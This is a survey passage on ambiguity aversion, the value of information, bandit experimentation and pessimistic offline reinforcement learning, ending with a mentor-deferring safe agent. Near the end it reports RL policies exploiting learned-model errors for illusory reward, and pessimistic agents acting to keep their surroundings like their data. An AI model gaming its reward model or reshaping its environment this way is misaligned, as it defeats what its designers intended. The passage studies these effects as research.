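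Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) instead restrict the set of probabilities an agent may hold. Under their condition, called rectangularity, an agent that considers some probability for the news and some probability for the outcome given that news must also consider the two combined. A maxmin agent with a rectangular set is dynamically consistent, and free information cannot hurt it.

The drawback of the condition is that it reverses Ellsberg's choice in the three-color urn. The agent considers it possible that only 15 of the 90 balls are yellow, and also that only a third of the non-yellow balls are black. Together, these possibilities imply an urn with 15 yellow, 25 black and 50 red balls, although the agent knows that exactly 30 are red. If the agent adds this impossible urn to its set, the bet on "black or yellow" is worth only 0.444 even without the news. Information no longer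 lowers the bet's value because the agent is already as pessimistic as the news would have made it. But the agent now prefers a bet on "red or yellow", which is worth 0.5.

Each of the three replies has a drawback, so information aversion is hard to defend as advice about how to choose. The objection is less relevant to whether people or machines will actually behave this way.

### Information that settles the question

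Complete information does not cause these problems. A player who learns the number on the ball drawn from the 21-ball urn can bet on it and win for certain. Li proved that an agent dislikes partial information about every fixed bet if and only if it values complete information at least as much as any partial information, whatever options it has.

Learning the mix of balls is harmless too. A player who counts the 3s and 4s and then hears the color can calculate the exact odds. If they choose the better bet each time, their overall chance of winning is at least 11/21, whatever the mix. This fits Snow's result that ambiguity-averse agents place extra value on information that resolves ambiguity. Hearing the color hurts the player only when they don't know enough about the urn to interpret it.

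Li also identifies a case in which free information, even if partial, is never worse than none. This holds when the agent's best choice without information is a sure payment, or a bet whose payoff the information would completely determine. The agent may still be unwilling to pay for the information.

### When the uncertainty resolves

An agent may care about when it gets information as well as what the information is. Whether it learns everything on Monday or on Friday is a separate question from whether it learns everything at once or part on Monday and the rest on Friday. Strzalecki (2013), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*, proved that maxmin is the only model of ambiguity aversion in which the agent is indifferent to whether uncertainty resolves early or late. In the other models, choosing how an agent treats ambiguity also constrains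 its preferences about timing.

Even a maxmin agent can prefer to learn everything at once rather than in stages. Kochov (2026), in *Ambiguity and the Value of Late Resolution of Uncertainty*, studies agents who face several sources of uncertainty and evaluate them by working backward. When two sources resolve together, one can hedge the other, but this benefit disappears if one of them resolves early. In Raiffa's example, a coin toss decides which color wins in a draw from an urn. A maxmin agent that thinks the urn is between 30 and 70 percent red values the bet at 0.5 if it will learn the results of the toss and the draw together, but at only 0.3 if it will see the coin first, so it would rather see the coin later.

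People's preferences about timing do not follow these models closely. In *Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity*, Zarate-Pina (2021) reports an online experiment with students that compared lotteries resolved in one step with lotteries resolved in two. When the odds were known, most participants preferred one step. When the odds were ambiguous, most preferred one step if the chance of winning was medium or high, but two steps if it was low. These preferences were unrelated to participants' attitudes to ambiguity.

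### When more information is always better

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives conditions under which a maxmin agent that updates each of its distributions separately never prefers worse information to better. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to approve a policy. The policy's effect in a study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population may differ by up to 1. Data from the study indicate the correct sign with probability p.

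Suppose first that the regulator also believes the average effect in the target population is zero. The average effect must then be t when the study effect is 2 and −t when the study effect is −2, for some t between 1 and 3. Before seeing any data, the regulator values a commitment to approve at zero. After bad news the worst case is t = 3, and after good news it is t = 1. Averaging the two worst cases gives a value of −(2p − 1), or −0.8 if the data are 90 percent accurate. More accurate data make the commitment look worse because the regulator again combines worst cases that cannot both be true.

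If the regulator drops the belief about the average, t can take a different value in each case, so the fears are compatible. The commitment is then worth −1 with or without the data.

In general, Lim requires the agent to have a single probability distribution over everything the data could help it distinguish, which here means the two possible study effects. All of its ambiguity must concern things the data cannot distinguish, and its doubts in one case must not be tied to its doubts in another. Under these conditions, an experiment that ranks higher in Blackwell's sense is worth at least as much in every decision problem, whether or not the agent can randomize. Free information therefore cannot hurt, since an uninformative experiment ranks below all the others. The 21-ball urn does not meet these conditions because the agent has no single probability that the ball is green, only a range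 from 5/21 to 16/21.

The same conditions limit what the agent can learn. Data can help the regulator judge which study effect is more likely, but they don't change its doubts about how the target population differs from the study population. The regulator therefore has a reason to collect data to make a better choice, but not to resolve those doubts.

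## Experimenting with uncertain options

An agent that looks inside an urn before betting risks nothing while it learns. Often, though, an agent can only learn how good an option is by choosing it and accepting the outcome. Patients usually learn whether a drug suits them by taking it, and a shop learns how much its customers will pay by raising its prices.

Theorists study such choices as bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, and learns what each one pays only by playing it. In an early experiment, *Sequential Choice Under Ambiguity*, subjects chose repeatedly between two imaginary airlines. They knew how often one airline's flights left on time but could learn about the other only by choosing it. Every choice in a bandit problem brings a payoff now and may also bring information that improves later choices.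 Choosing the option that currently looks best is called exploitation, and choosing an option to learn about it is called exploration.

The problem went unsolved for decades. Cohen's *Uncertain Bandits* quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that it so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as sabotage. In 1974, John Gittins and David Jones published a solution for a large class of cases. It gives each option a score, now called the Gittins index, that depends only on what the agent knows about that option.

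The index is the sure payment per period that makes two plans equally good for the agent: taking the payment from the start, or trying the option first and switching to the payment whenever it likes. If trying one option reveals nothing about the others, and the agent discounts future payoffs at a constant rate over an unlimited horizon, its best plan is always to choose the option with the highest index. An untried option usually has an index above its average payoff, because the agent can keep it if it turns out well and drop it if it doesn't.

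### A two-period example

An agent chooses between two options in each of two periods. The known option pays 0.5 per period. The new option either always pays 1 or always pays 0, so a single trial shows which type it is. Let p be the chance that it is good. An agent that tries it first will keep it in the second period if it is good and return to the known option if it is bad. The plans have these values:

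Known option twice: 1

New option first: p + p·1 + (1 − p)·0.5 = 0.5 + 1.5p

A Bayesian agent, which holds a single probability, tries the new option if it puts p at 0.5, because the trial is then worth 1.25 and keeping the known option in both periods is worth 1. A maxmin agent that thinks p could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 evaluates the trial at the lowest value, 0.3. This makes the trial worth only 0.95, so the agent keeps the known option in both periods.

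If the agent can buy a report on the new option's type before choosing, it gets a total of 2 after a good report and 1 after a bad one, so the informed plan is worth 1 + p. For the Bayesian agent this is 1.50, which is 0.25 more than it expects from trying the new option. For the maxmin agent it is 1.30, which is 0.30 more than it gets from the known option. The maxmin agent, which refuses to experiment, would therefore pay more for the report.

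The trial and the report provide the same information. But in the maxmin agent's worst case, the trial lowers the expected payoff by 0.20 in the first period, because the new option yields 0.3 on average instead of 0.5, and the information raises it by only 0.15 in the second. With the report, the agent learns without first having to take the ambiguous option, so it can use the information in both periods, for a total gain of 0.30.

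The table extends the example to other ranges. With two periods, the new option's index is 2p/(1 + p), which the maxmin agent calculates from its lowest p.

| Chance that the new option is good | Value of trying it first | Tries it? | Index | Price for a report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 0.5 | 1.25 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.10 | Yes | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.95 | No | 0.46 | 0.30 |
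| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.65 | No | 0.18 | 0.10 |

As the range widens, the index falls steadily, but the price the agent would pay for the report rises and then falls. It peaks at 0.33 when the lowest chance is one third, the point at which the agent stops being willing to try the new option. With a wider range, the agent would choose the known option without the report, so the report's benefit is ambiguous and shrinks as the worst case gets worse. With a range of 0.1 to 0.9, the maxmin agent would pay less for the report than the Bayesian. Li, in *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity*, showed more generally that the value of information does not always rise with ambiguity aversion.

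### Low indexes and high prices in the laboratory

Anderson (2012) tested whether people behave like the agent in the table's third row. Subjects faced six bandit problems with two arms each. For each problem, Anderson elicited a Gittins index and the amount the subject would pay to learn an arm's true average payoff. The indexes were significantly lower than optimal, and subjects were willing to pay significantly more than the optimal amount for the information.

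The combination is informative because simpler explanations predict different results. For example, someone who failed to see the use of information would set both numbers too low. Anderson's (2001) doctoral thesis, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, describes a matching experiment and two others that tested rival explanations. In one, subjects experimented too little even though experimenting had no cost and the arms were equally risky once their averages were known. The other tested whether people give too much weight to immediate payoffs. That explanation did not fit well either, because the subjects' bias toward the present changed over time, while the theory requires it to stay constant.

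Ambiguity aversion does not perfectly explain the low indexes. University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application*, a web page about the experiments, describes tasks in which an arm either pays or does not pay in each period. Its chance of paying is drawn from a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for unknown probabilities. The thesis defines ambiguity aversion as a dislike of variance in that distribution. Subjects who disliked variance should have made larger errors when the variance was higher, but their errors changed only with the number of periods and not with small changes in the mean or variance. Anderson concluded that ambiguity aversion and mental shortcuts in solving a hard planning problem are both likely causes of the low indexes.

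A different experiment found that ambiguity-averse people explore more. Engle-Warnick and Laszlo (2016), in *Learning-by-Doing in an Ambiguous Environment*, first measured ambiguity aversion by how often subjects gave up 50 cents to replace unknown odds with even ones. About a month later, 72 of the subjects returned to play a 25-round game in which they decided when to switch permanently from an old technology to a better one. A computer needed time to learn the new technology, so switching early was costly. Switching in round 8 earned the most, about $20 on average, compared with about $9 for never switching. Subjects did not know how their earnings depended on the round they chose, but they could practice the whole game as often as they liked for 50 cents each time.

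Subjects who were more averse to ambiguity bought more practice games, and those who were more averse to risk bought fewer. Both effects were statistically significant in a regression, although the raw correlations were only 0.21 and −0.17. However, ambiguity aversion had no effect on earnings, and people who practiced four times earned less than people who never practiced.

Practice games in Engle-Warnick and Laszlo's experiment paid nothing, so a player who got a bad result lost only the 50-cent fee. Although they describe practice as exploration, it was closer to buying information than to trying a new option. Their result therefore agrees with the high payments for information in Anderson's experiment and does not contradict the low indexes.

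### Ambiguity about an option and about its rivals

Maxmin agents can also use an index. *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* (Li, 2019) extends the theorem of Gittins and Jones to agents that consider a set of probability distributions. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2019) obtains a similar result for a broader class of uncertainty-averse agents, but has to relax the definition of an optimal plan.

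In Li's model, the incentive to try an option falls when that option becomes more ambiguous and rises when the alternatives become more ambiguous. Suppose the average payoff of the known option in the two-period example could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, instead of exactly 0.5. A maxmin agent now values it at 0.4 per period. The new option's index is still 0.46, so the agent tries the new option. An ambiguity-averse agent avoids new options because it understands its current option better, so it will experiment more if it becomes less sure of its current option's payoff.

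Risk typically has the opposite effect. If a Bayesian agent thinks the new option is equally likely to pay 0.25 or 0.75 in every period, trying it first is worth 1.125. If the possible payoffs are instead 0 and 1, trying it first is worth 1.25. The wider spread raises the payoff in the good case, and the agent limits the loss in the bad case by switching back after one period. Li suggests that ambiguity might explain why people are slow to try new technologies and products, which greater risk alone would not explain.

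A simpler explanation is pessimism. In the two-period example, a Bayesian agent that gave the new option a 30 percent chance of being good would make the same choices as a maxmin agent with a range of 0.3 to 0.7, and would pay the same 0.30 for the report. Li proved that this equivalence does not hold in general. A maxmin agent's index is never higher than the lowest index for any single distribution in its set, but it can be lower. When it is lower, no Bayesian with a fixed pessimistic belief would reproduce the agent's behavior.

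Pourbabaee (2021), in *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, calculated how much ambiguity aversion discourages experimentation. The agent divides its time between a safe arm with a known return r and an uncertain arm whose true return is either low or high. Random shocks blur the uncertain arm's returns. The agent does not fully trust its model of these shocks and has Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences. Its best plan is to use the uncertain arm only while it believes that the chance of a high return is above this threshold:

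threshold = (k − 1)·η / (k − η), where η = (r − low + cost) / (high − low)

Here k is a number greater than 1 that increases with the noise and with the agent's impatience. The cost is the price of ambiguity, σ²δ/(2α), where σ measures the noise, δ is the discount rate, and a smaller α means more ambiguity aversion. The agent incurs this cost for as long as it uses the uncertain arm. Learning about the arm's return does not reduce the cost, which does not depend on the agent's beliefs about that return.

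In an example where the safe arm returns 0.5, the uncertain arm returns 0 or 1, the noise is 1 and the discount rate is 10 percent, an agent without ambiguity aversion keeps experimenting until the chance of a high return falls below 13 percent. An ambiguity penalty of 0.2 raises this threshold to 25 percent, and a penalty of 0.4 raises it to 57 percent. If the penalty is 0.5 or more, the agent never uses the uncertain arm.

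Pourbabaee also considered an expert who provides a stream of unambiguous information about the uncertain arm. The expert always raises the threshold for choosing that arm, because an agent that can learn from the expert while collecting the safe return has less reason to experiment. The formula gives the same result when the ambiguity cost is zero, so ambiguity aversion does not cause the rise. The expert's advice is most valuable to an agent that would only just choose the uncertain arm without it.

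### Certainty traps

A cautious agent may be badly mistaken about the options it does not use and never find out. Battigalli, Cerreia Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and model uncertainty*, studied choices that are best given the agent's beliefs and that produce no evidence against those beliefs. The set of such choices grows with ambiguity aversion, because long use reveals a familiar option's odds while the other options remain ambiguous. Battigalli and colleagues call the result a kind of "status quo bias".

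Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, studied an agent that follows the smooth model, cares about the future and experiments when it seems worthwhile. They found that ambiguity aversion makes this agent more likely to end up in a certainty trap, where it permanently keeps a poor option because it understands that option and never tries the alternatives.

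In one of their examples, a monopolist meets a new customer every day and can charge a low or a high price. Suppose a sale earns $4 at the low price and $10 at the high price. The monopolist knows that 90 percent of customers will accept the low price, so that price earns $3.60 a day on average. It doesn't know whether 80 percent of customers would accept the high price or none would, and it considers the two equally likely. The high price therefore earns an average of either $8 a day or nothing.

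Suppose 80 percent of customers would in fact accept the high price, and the monopolist considers only the next sale. If it is neutral about ambiguity, it values the high price at $4 and tries it. The first customer has an 80 percent chance of buying. A purchase proves that demand is strong, so the monopolist keeps the high price. If the customer refuses, the monopolist lowers its estimate of the chance of strong demand to one in six. The high price now seems worth only $1.33 a day, so the monopolist returns to the low price for good.

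An ambiguity-averse monopolist with a square-root curve values the high price at $2 and never tries it. It gives up $4.40 a day, and nothing it observes at the low price will reveal the mistake. Ambiguity-neutral learners can also get stuck at the low price, but in this example ambiguity aversion raises the chance of that from 20 percent to 100 percent.

Battigalli and colleagues proved that if an ambiguity-neutral agent would choose an option with known odds, an ambiguity-averse agent with the same beliefs would too. When only one option is ambiguous, the averse agent stops choosing it no later than the neutral agent does, and settles on the truly best option only when the neutral agent would too. These results compare averse agents with neutral ones when agents are patient, and extend to any two degrees of ambiguity aversion when agents consider only the current period.

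Battigalli and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem surprising, since one might expect an agent that dislikes uncertainty to experiment more to get rid of it. They reply that such an agent would typically pay more to eliminate its uncertainty, but in their model it cannot buy information. It can learn only by choosing options whose odds it does not know, which it dislikes.

### Learning for too long or stopping too soon

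Many decisions fall between trying an option and buying a complete report. A company can pay for research month by month and decide when it has seen enough. It does not have to depend on the uncertain option while it learns. Deciding when to stop is an optimal stopping problem.

*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) analyzes an agent that can pay to observe noisy signals before betting on either the color drawn from an ambiguous urn or an urn with known odds. If there is enough ambiguity, the agent doesn't sample at all. Below that cutoff, more ambiguity makes it sample for longer. If it starts sampling, it always ends by betting on the ambiguous urn, because if it were going to choose the known urn, it would have done so at the start and saved the cost of sampling. In the paper's two-period example, the amount the agent would pay for information also rises with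 ambiguity up to a point and then falls.

The agent in that model does not change its mind about its plans. In *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2024) allow an agent's earlier and later preferences to conflict, and find that ambiguity can prolong learning or end it too early. Their agent follows the maxmin rule and updates each of its probabilities separately.

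They give the example of a biotech firm testing whether a drug works. Suppose the right decision, to launch a drug that works or abandon one that doesn't, is worth 1, and the wrong decision is worth 0. Research costs 0.1 a month. If the drug works, research produces conclusive proof at an average rate of once a month. If it doesn't, no proof ever arrives, so each month without proof makes it less likely that the drug works. A Bayesian firm gives up when the chance that the drug works falls to 10 percent, because another month of research would then cost as much as it is expected to gain. A firm that starts at 50 percent gives up after 2.2 months.

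Now suppose the firm starts with a range of 30 to 70 percent for the probability that the drug works. It fears both wasting money on a drug that doesn't work and abandoning one that does. After a long search without proof, the firm is close to giving up, and the second fear dominates. It then judges its options by the highest probability in its range and continues until even that has fallen to 10 percent. This takes 3.0 months, over a third longer than the Bayesian search.

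Early in the search, the firm worries more about wasting money. It foresees that it will later refuse to give up, which it now considers a mistake. If it cannot commit to a stopping date, its only protection is to quit before its preferences change. In the solution that Auster and colleagues derive, the firm quits at random to hedge between its two fears. With the numbers above, a firm that has found no proof has about a 14 percent chance of giving up between roughly day 9 and day 28. If it does not quit then, it continues for the full 3.0 months.

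More ambiguity makes the earliest possible stopping time earlier and the latest one later. A naive agent, which doesn't foresee its change of mind, never quits early and always searches for longer than the Bayesian. Random stopping helps only if the agent regards randomizing as a hedge. But Auster and colleagues found that an agent facing enough ambiguity still quits early when it can't randomize, though at a single point instead of over an interval.

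The model predicts that the same people will be both indecisive and hasty. Auster and colleagues cite a survey in which indecision and impulsiveness were positively correlated, but they consider it unclear whether ambiguity aversion explains the correlation.

### When ambiguity-averse learners experiment less

Ambiguity-averse agents experiment less than other agents with the same beliefs and patience when they can learn about an ambiguous option only by choosing it and the alternative has known odds. They may still experiment to some extent.

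If the choice in the two-period example lasts for T periods, trying the new option is worthwhile whenever its chance of being good is above 1/(T + 1), a threshold that falls as T grows. A maxmin agent with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 refuses to try it when there are two periods but tries it when there are three. With a range of 0.1 to 0.9, the agent tries it only when there are at least ten. An agent refuses however long the choice lasts only if its range includes zero, which means it cannot rule out that the new option is certain to be bad.

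When an ambiguity-averse agent can buy information separately, its aversion alone no longer determines how much it will learn. It may pay more than an ambiguity-neutral agent for a complete report, as Anderson's subjects did. It is less reliably willing to pay for partial information. Battigalli and colleagues show that it may refuse to pay even a tiny fee if it expects not to act on what it learns.

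Even when the agent learns only from its own choices, the claim can be false if the most informative option is not the most ambiguous one. In another example from Battigalli and colleagues, an agent can bet aggressively, bet conservatively or not bet. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. The aggressive bet pays 10 or nothing, with a 90 percent chance of winning in good conditions and 10 percent in bad ones. The conservative bet pays 5 in good conditions and 4 in bad ones, so its payoff reveals the conditions at once. Not betting pays 4.2.

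Suppose conditions are good and the agent considers only the current period. If it is neutral about ambiguity, it bets aggressively. It then has a 10 percent chance of winning nothing, in which case it concludes that conditions are probably bad and never bets again. A moderately ambiguity-averse agent bets conservatively, learns that conditions are good and bets aggressively from then on. Battigalli and colleagues think cases like this, where the cautious choice is also the informative one, are unlikely in practice. But pilot projects and small test orders resemble the conservative bet, so such cases may be more common than they suppose.

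## Pessimistic learning algorithms and the preference for familiar states

A certainty trap is a failure to experiment. But an agent that cannot experiment may do best by sticking to what it understands, and engineers build that tendency into some learning algorithms. They use it mostly in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from a fixed record of past behavior and cannot try anything itself. The record might contain hospital treatments and their outcomes, or hours of human driving. Letting an untrained agent experiment in either setting would be dangerous.

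### Why rarely tried actions look too good

An action's value, or Q-value, is the total reward an agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterward. An offline agent estimates these values from the record and favors the actions with the highest estimates. Because some estimates are too high and others too low, the action with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an agent acting in the world would correct such an error by trying the action. An offline agent can't try the action, so it can't correct the error this way.

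Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) show in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that the problem arises even in a simple bandit setting. Suppose one action has a true average reward of 0.5 and appears 100 times in the record, while 20 others have a true average of zero and appear once each. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for the good action will usually be within about 0.1 of the truth. But the highest of the 20 single results will average about 1.87, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a worthless one more than 99 percent of the time.

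A pessimistic algorithm remedies this by lowering the estimated value of actions on which the agent has little data. With a penalty of 3/√n for an action that appears n times in the data, the good action loses 0.3 and each of the others loses 3. The agent then picks a worthless action only about 1.4 percent of the time.

### Four ways to build in pessimism

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract the penalty from the reward. Their algorithm first trains neural networks on the record to predict the next state and the reward, and the agent then practices inside this learned model as if it were a simulator. The model is unreliable far from the data, so the agent practices with a reduced reward:

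penalized reward = predicted reward − λ·u

Here u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets how much the estimate counts. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized total reward is never higher than what it would really earn. In practice nobody can guarantee such a u. Yu and colleagues train several networks, use the largest standard deviation any of them predicts as u, and choose λ by hand.

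Their estimate deliberately includes aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty, so the agent avoids places where the outcome is random even if it knows the odds exactly, which goes beyond ambiguity aversion. The general text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical penalty as disagreement between the networks, which measures epistemic uncertainty.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. Its algorithm labels a state-action pair as known if it can guarantee that the model is accurate there, and as unknown otherwise. In the altered model, any unknown pair sends the agent to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives it a reward of −κ at every step. A MOPO agent may cross an uncertain region if the reward on the other side is large enough, but a MOReL agent can't reach that reward in its model because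 the first unknown action sends it to HALT.

Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning or CQL, needs no model of the environment. It adjusts the value estimates to minimize this sum:

α·(average value of the actions the policy favors − average value of the recorded actions) + prediction error

The first part lowers the estimated values of actions the policy favors and raises those of recorded actions. The prediction error keeps the values of recorded actions close to what the data support, but there are no data for unrecorded actions, so their values fall. If α is large enough, the estimated value of the whole policy is no higher than its true value. The α needed for this shrinks as the record grows.

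The oldest of the four approaches comes from operations research. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent considers a set of possible transition probabilities and values a policy by its expected total reward under the worst of them. This is maxmin expected utility applied to a sequence of choices. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the approach to work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2005. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes this decision maker as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse".

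Finding the worst case is NP-hard in general, so most researchers assume a version of Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity, in which the worst case in one state places no limits on the worst case in another. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), this assumption fails if one unknown quantity affects the transitions out of two different states. Suppose heavy rain would slow traffic on a valley road and speed it up on a hill road. Rectangularity would allow both roads to be slow at once, even though that cannot happen.

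### The theoretical case for pessimism

Jin and colleagues analyze an algorithm that works backward from the last step of a task. At each step it estimates the value of every action, subtracts a penalty Γ, and chooses the action with the highest result. If the penalty is always at least as large as the estimation error, the policy it learns falls short of the best possible policy by no more than this amount:

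shortfall ≤ 2 × the expected sum of the penalties Γ along the path of the best policy

The bound depends only on how well the record covers what the best policy would do. Having little data on bad actions does not weaken it, because the penalty stops those actions from looking good by luck. If the record covers the best policy well, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that when rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, no algorithm can give a much better worst-case guarantee from the same data.

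Their penalty is an exploration bonus with its sign reversed. Agents that can act often follow the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which adds a bonus to the value of any action they have rarely tried. Trying the action either reveals a good option or lowers the estimate and shrinks the bonus, which corrects the overestimate. An offline agent gets no new data, so it cannot correct an overestimate this way.

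### A familiar route and a new one

An agent estimates that a familiar route is worth 5, with an uncertainty of 0.2, and that a new route is worth 7, with an uncertainty of 1.5. The table shows the value of each route under different rules.

| Rule | Familiar route | New route | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty, weight 2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | Familiar |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | New |
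| No adjustment | 5.0 | 7.0 | New |
| Bonus, weight 1 | 5.2 | 8.5 | New |
| Bonus, weight 2 | 5.4 | 10.0 | New |

The agent switches to the familiar route when the penalty weight exceeds about 1.54. With a bonus instead, it always chooses the new route, because that route has both the higher estimate and the greater uncertainty.

Now suppose the agent can travel and learn. Let the uncertainty be 6/√n after n trips, so the record contains 900 trips on the familiar route and 16 on the new one. An agent with a penalty weight of 2 takes the familiar route. After 2,700 more trips, its uncertainty about that route has halved and the route's penalized value has risen to 4.8, while the new route's value is still 4.0. Ten more trips on the new route, averaging 7, would have changed the original choice, but the agent never makes them.

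Optimism can also lead to losses. If the new route is really worth only 4, an agent with a bonus weight of 2 will make roughly 120 trips on it before going back, losing an average of 1 per trip.

### How well the penalties work

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 datasets recorded from simulated walking, running and hopping robots. It scored higher than the same algorithm without a penalty on 11 of them. The exception was a hopping task whose data included a million steps of expert behavior. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, MOPO scored 23.7 on this task, the version without a penalty scored 56.0, and simple imitation of the recorded behavior scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to match an expert whose behavior is in the data.

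The right weight, λ, depends on the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports tests on data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy exploited errors in the learned model and earned high rewards that existed only in that model. With λ at 2.0 or above, it stayed where the model was confident and became too conservative. A λ of 1.0 worked best.

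Researchers still use all these ideas, mostly as parts of newer methods or as baselines. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm equivalent to planning with a HALT state like MOReL's. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) uses CQL as a baseline for steering a finished policy toward new goals. The steered policy beat the original in only 4 of 12 tests. Others question whether explicit penalties are necessary. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) develops a Bayesian alternative and proves that it can have an advantage.

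### When a pessimistic agent can act

Engineers often train an agent offline, on recorded data, and then let it continue learning in the world. Pessimism can hinder this later learning, depending on how much the world differs from the data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares four policies trained on the same data, ranging from one that only maximized predicted reward to one that only minimized uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy earned the most reward when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic one did when the rewards and physics changed. The same reversal appeared in four further settings. The paper proposes keeping a range of policies and letting the agent choose among them as it continues learning.

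More exploration does not always help. In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, Wang, White and White (2025) found that with many algorithms for this stage, the agent either got worse at first, because exploration overrode what it had learned offline, or improved very slowly. Their algorithm allows more exploration only as the agent's measured performance supports it.

A cautious agent's choices can also preserve its uncertainty. *The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) models a seller that repeatedly builds a new set of plausible demand models around its latest estimate, instead of updating the old set. This can lead the seller to charge a lower price, which reveals less about demand and leaves the seller uncertain when it next rebuilds the set.

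A pessimistic agent can still go beyond what it has seen. Yu and colleagues gave MOPO a record of a simulated cheetah running and rewarded it for jumping. It scored 4,017, more than twice the best attempt in the record and about a third more than the version without a penalty. The model predicted well enough beyond the data for the extra reward to outweigh the penalty. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise found that uncertainty estimates detect errors in the model's predictions well but distance from the data less well. A MOPO agent therefore prefers states its model can predict, which are usually but not always familiar.

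### Staying within the data

A sufficiently pessimistic agent plans ahead to stay in familiar states. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) discovered this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training agents on the wrong rewards. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards. The agents still often hopped better and went longer without falling than the robot in the recorded data.

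A small grid world, where the agent must reach a key and avoid lava, shows why. Recorded attempts ended early if they touched the lava, but those that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic agent assigns a low value to whatever follows the end of a recording, so it looks for paths with long recordings, which lead to the key. It solved the task with each of the wrong rewards, while an agent that only imitated the record failed.

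Li and colleagues prove that sufficiently pessimistic algorithms, including MOPO and MOReL, act as if they were required to stay within their training data. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct", although the agent isn't trying to preserve its existence. The instinct helps only if the data mostly show good behavior. They warn that if the data favor behavior the user doesn't want, even the correct reward may not produce the right policy.

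This incentive can lead an agent to control its surroundings. Suppose a delivery robot has data on only one floor of a building. If someone leaves the door to the stairs open, the robot has a 10 percent chance of ending up on another floor, where it incurs a penalty of 50. Closing the door carries a penalty of 1 for lost time but avoids an expected penalty of 5, so the robot closes it. But if the data contain no example of closing a door, that action is also unfamiliar and carries the same penalty of 50, so the robot leaves the door open. Pessimism can therefore motivate an agent to keep its surroundings similar to those in its data, but it discourages the agent from using unfamiliar actions to do so.

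### An agent that asks for help

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter wanted it to avoid disasters that its designers had not thought to describe. They argue that robust Markov decision processes don't achieve this, because an agent using them needs roughly accurate probabilities for every state and can get those only by visiting the states it should avoid.

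Their agent holds a probability distribution over many models of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule. It selects models in descending order of probability until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Raising β adds less likely models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities. It calculates how well that mentor would do in that world, and defers if the result exceeds the agent's worst-case value plus a random positive amount. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent's worst-case value is 0.46, and the sampled mentor would earn 0.80. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent has a 17 percent chance of deferring. It always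 defers if its worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened:

probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially assigns to the true model of the world. The proof uses a second model, identical to the true one except that all rewards become zero forever once E occurs. The agent initially considers this model c times as likely as the true one. Both models make the same predictions until E occurs, so no evidence before then can distinguish them. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the agent's set, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers.

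The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the chance of failure below 1 percent takes a β of more than 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent gives the true model more weight before it takes over. The proofs assume that the true model is among those the agent considers, and they set no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. The calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models. Designers must also trust the mentor, because the guarantee does not cover events the mentor causes.

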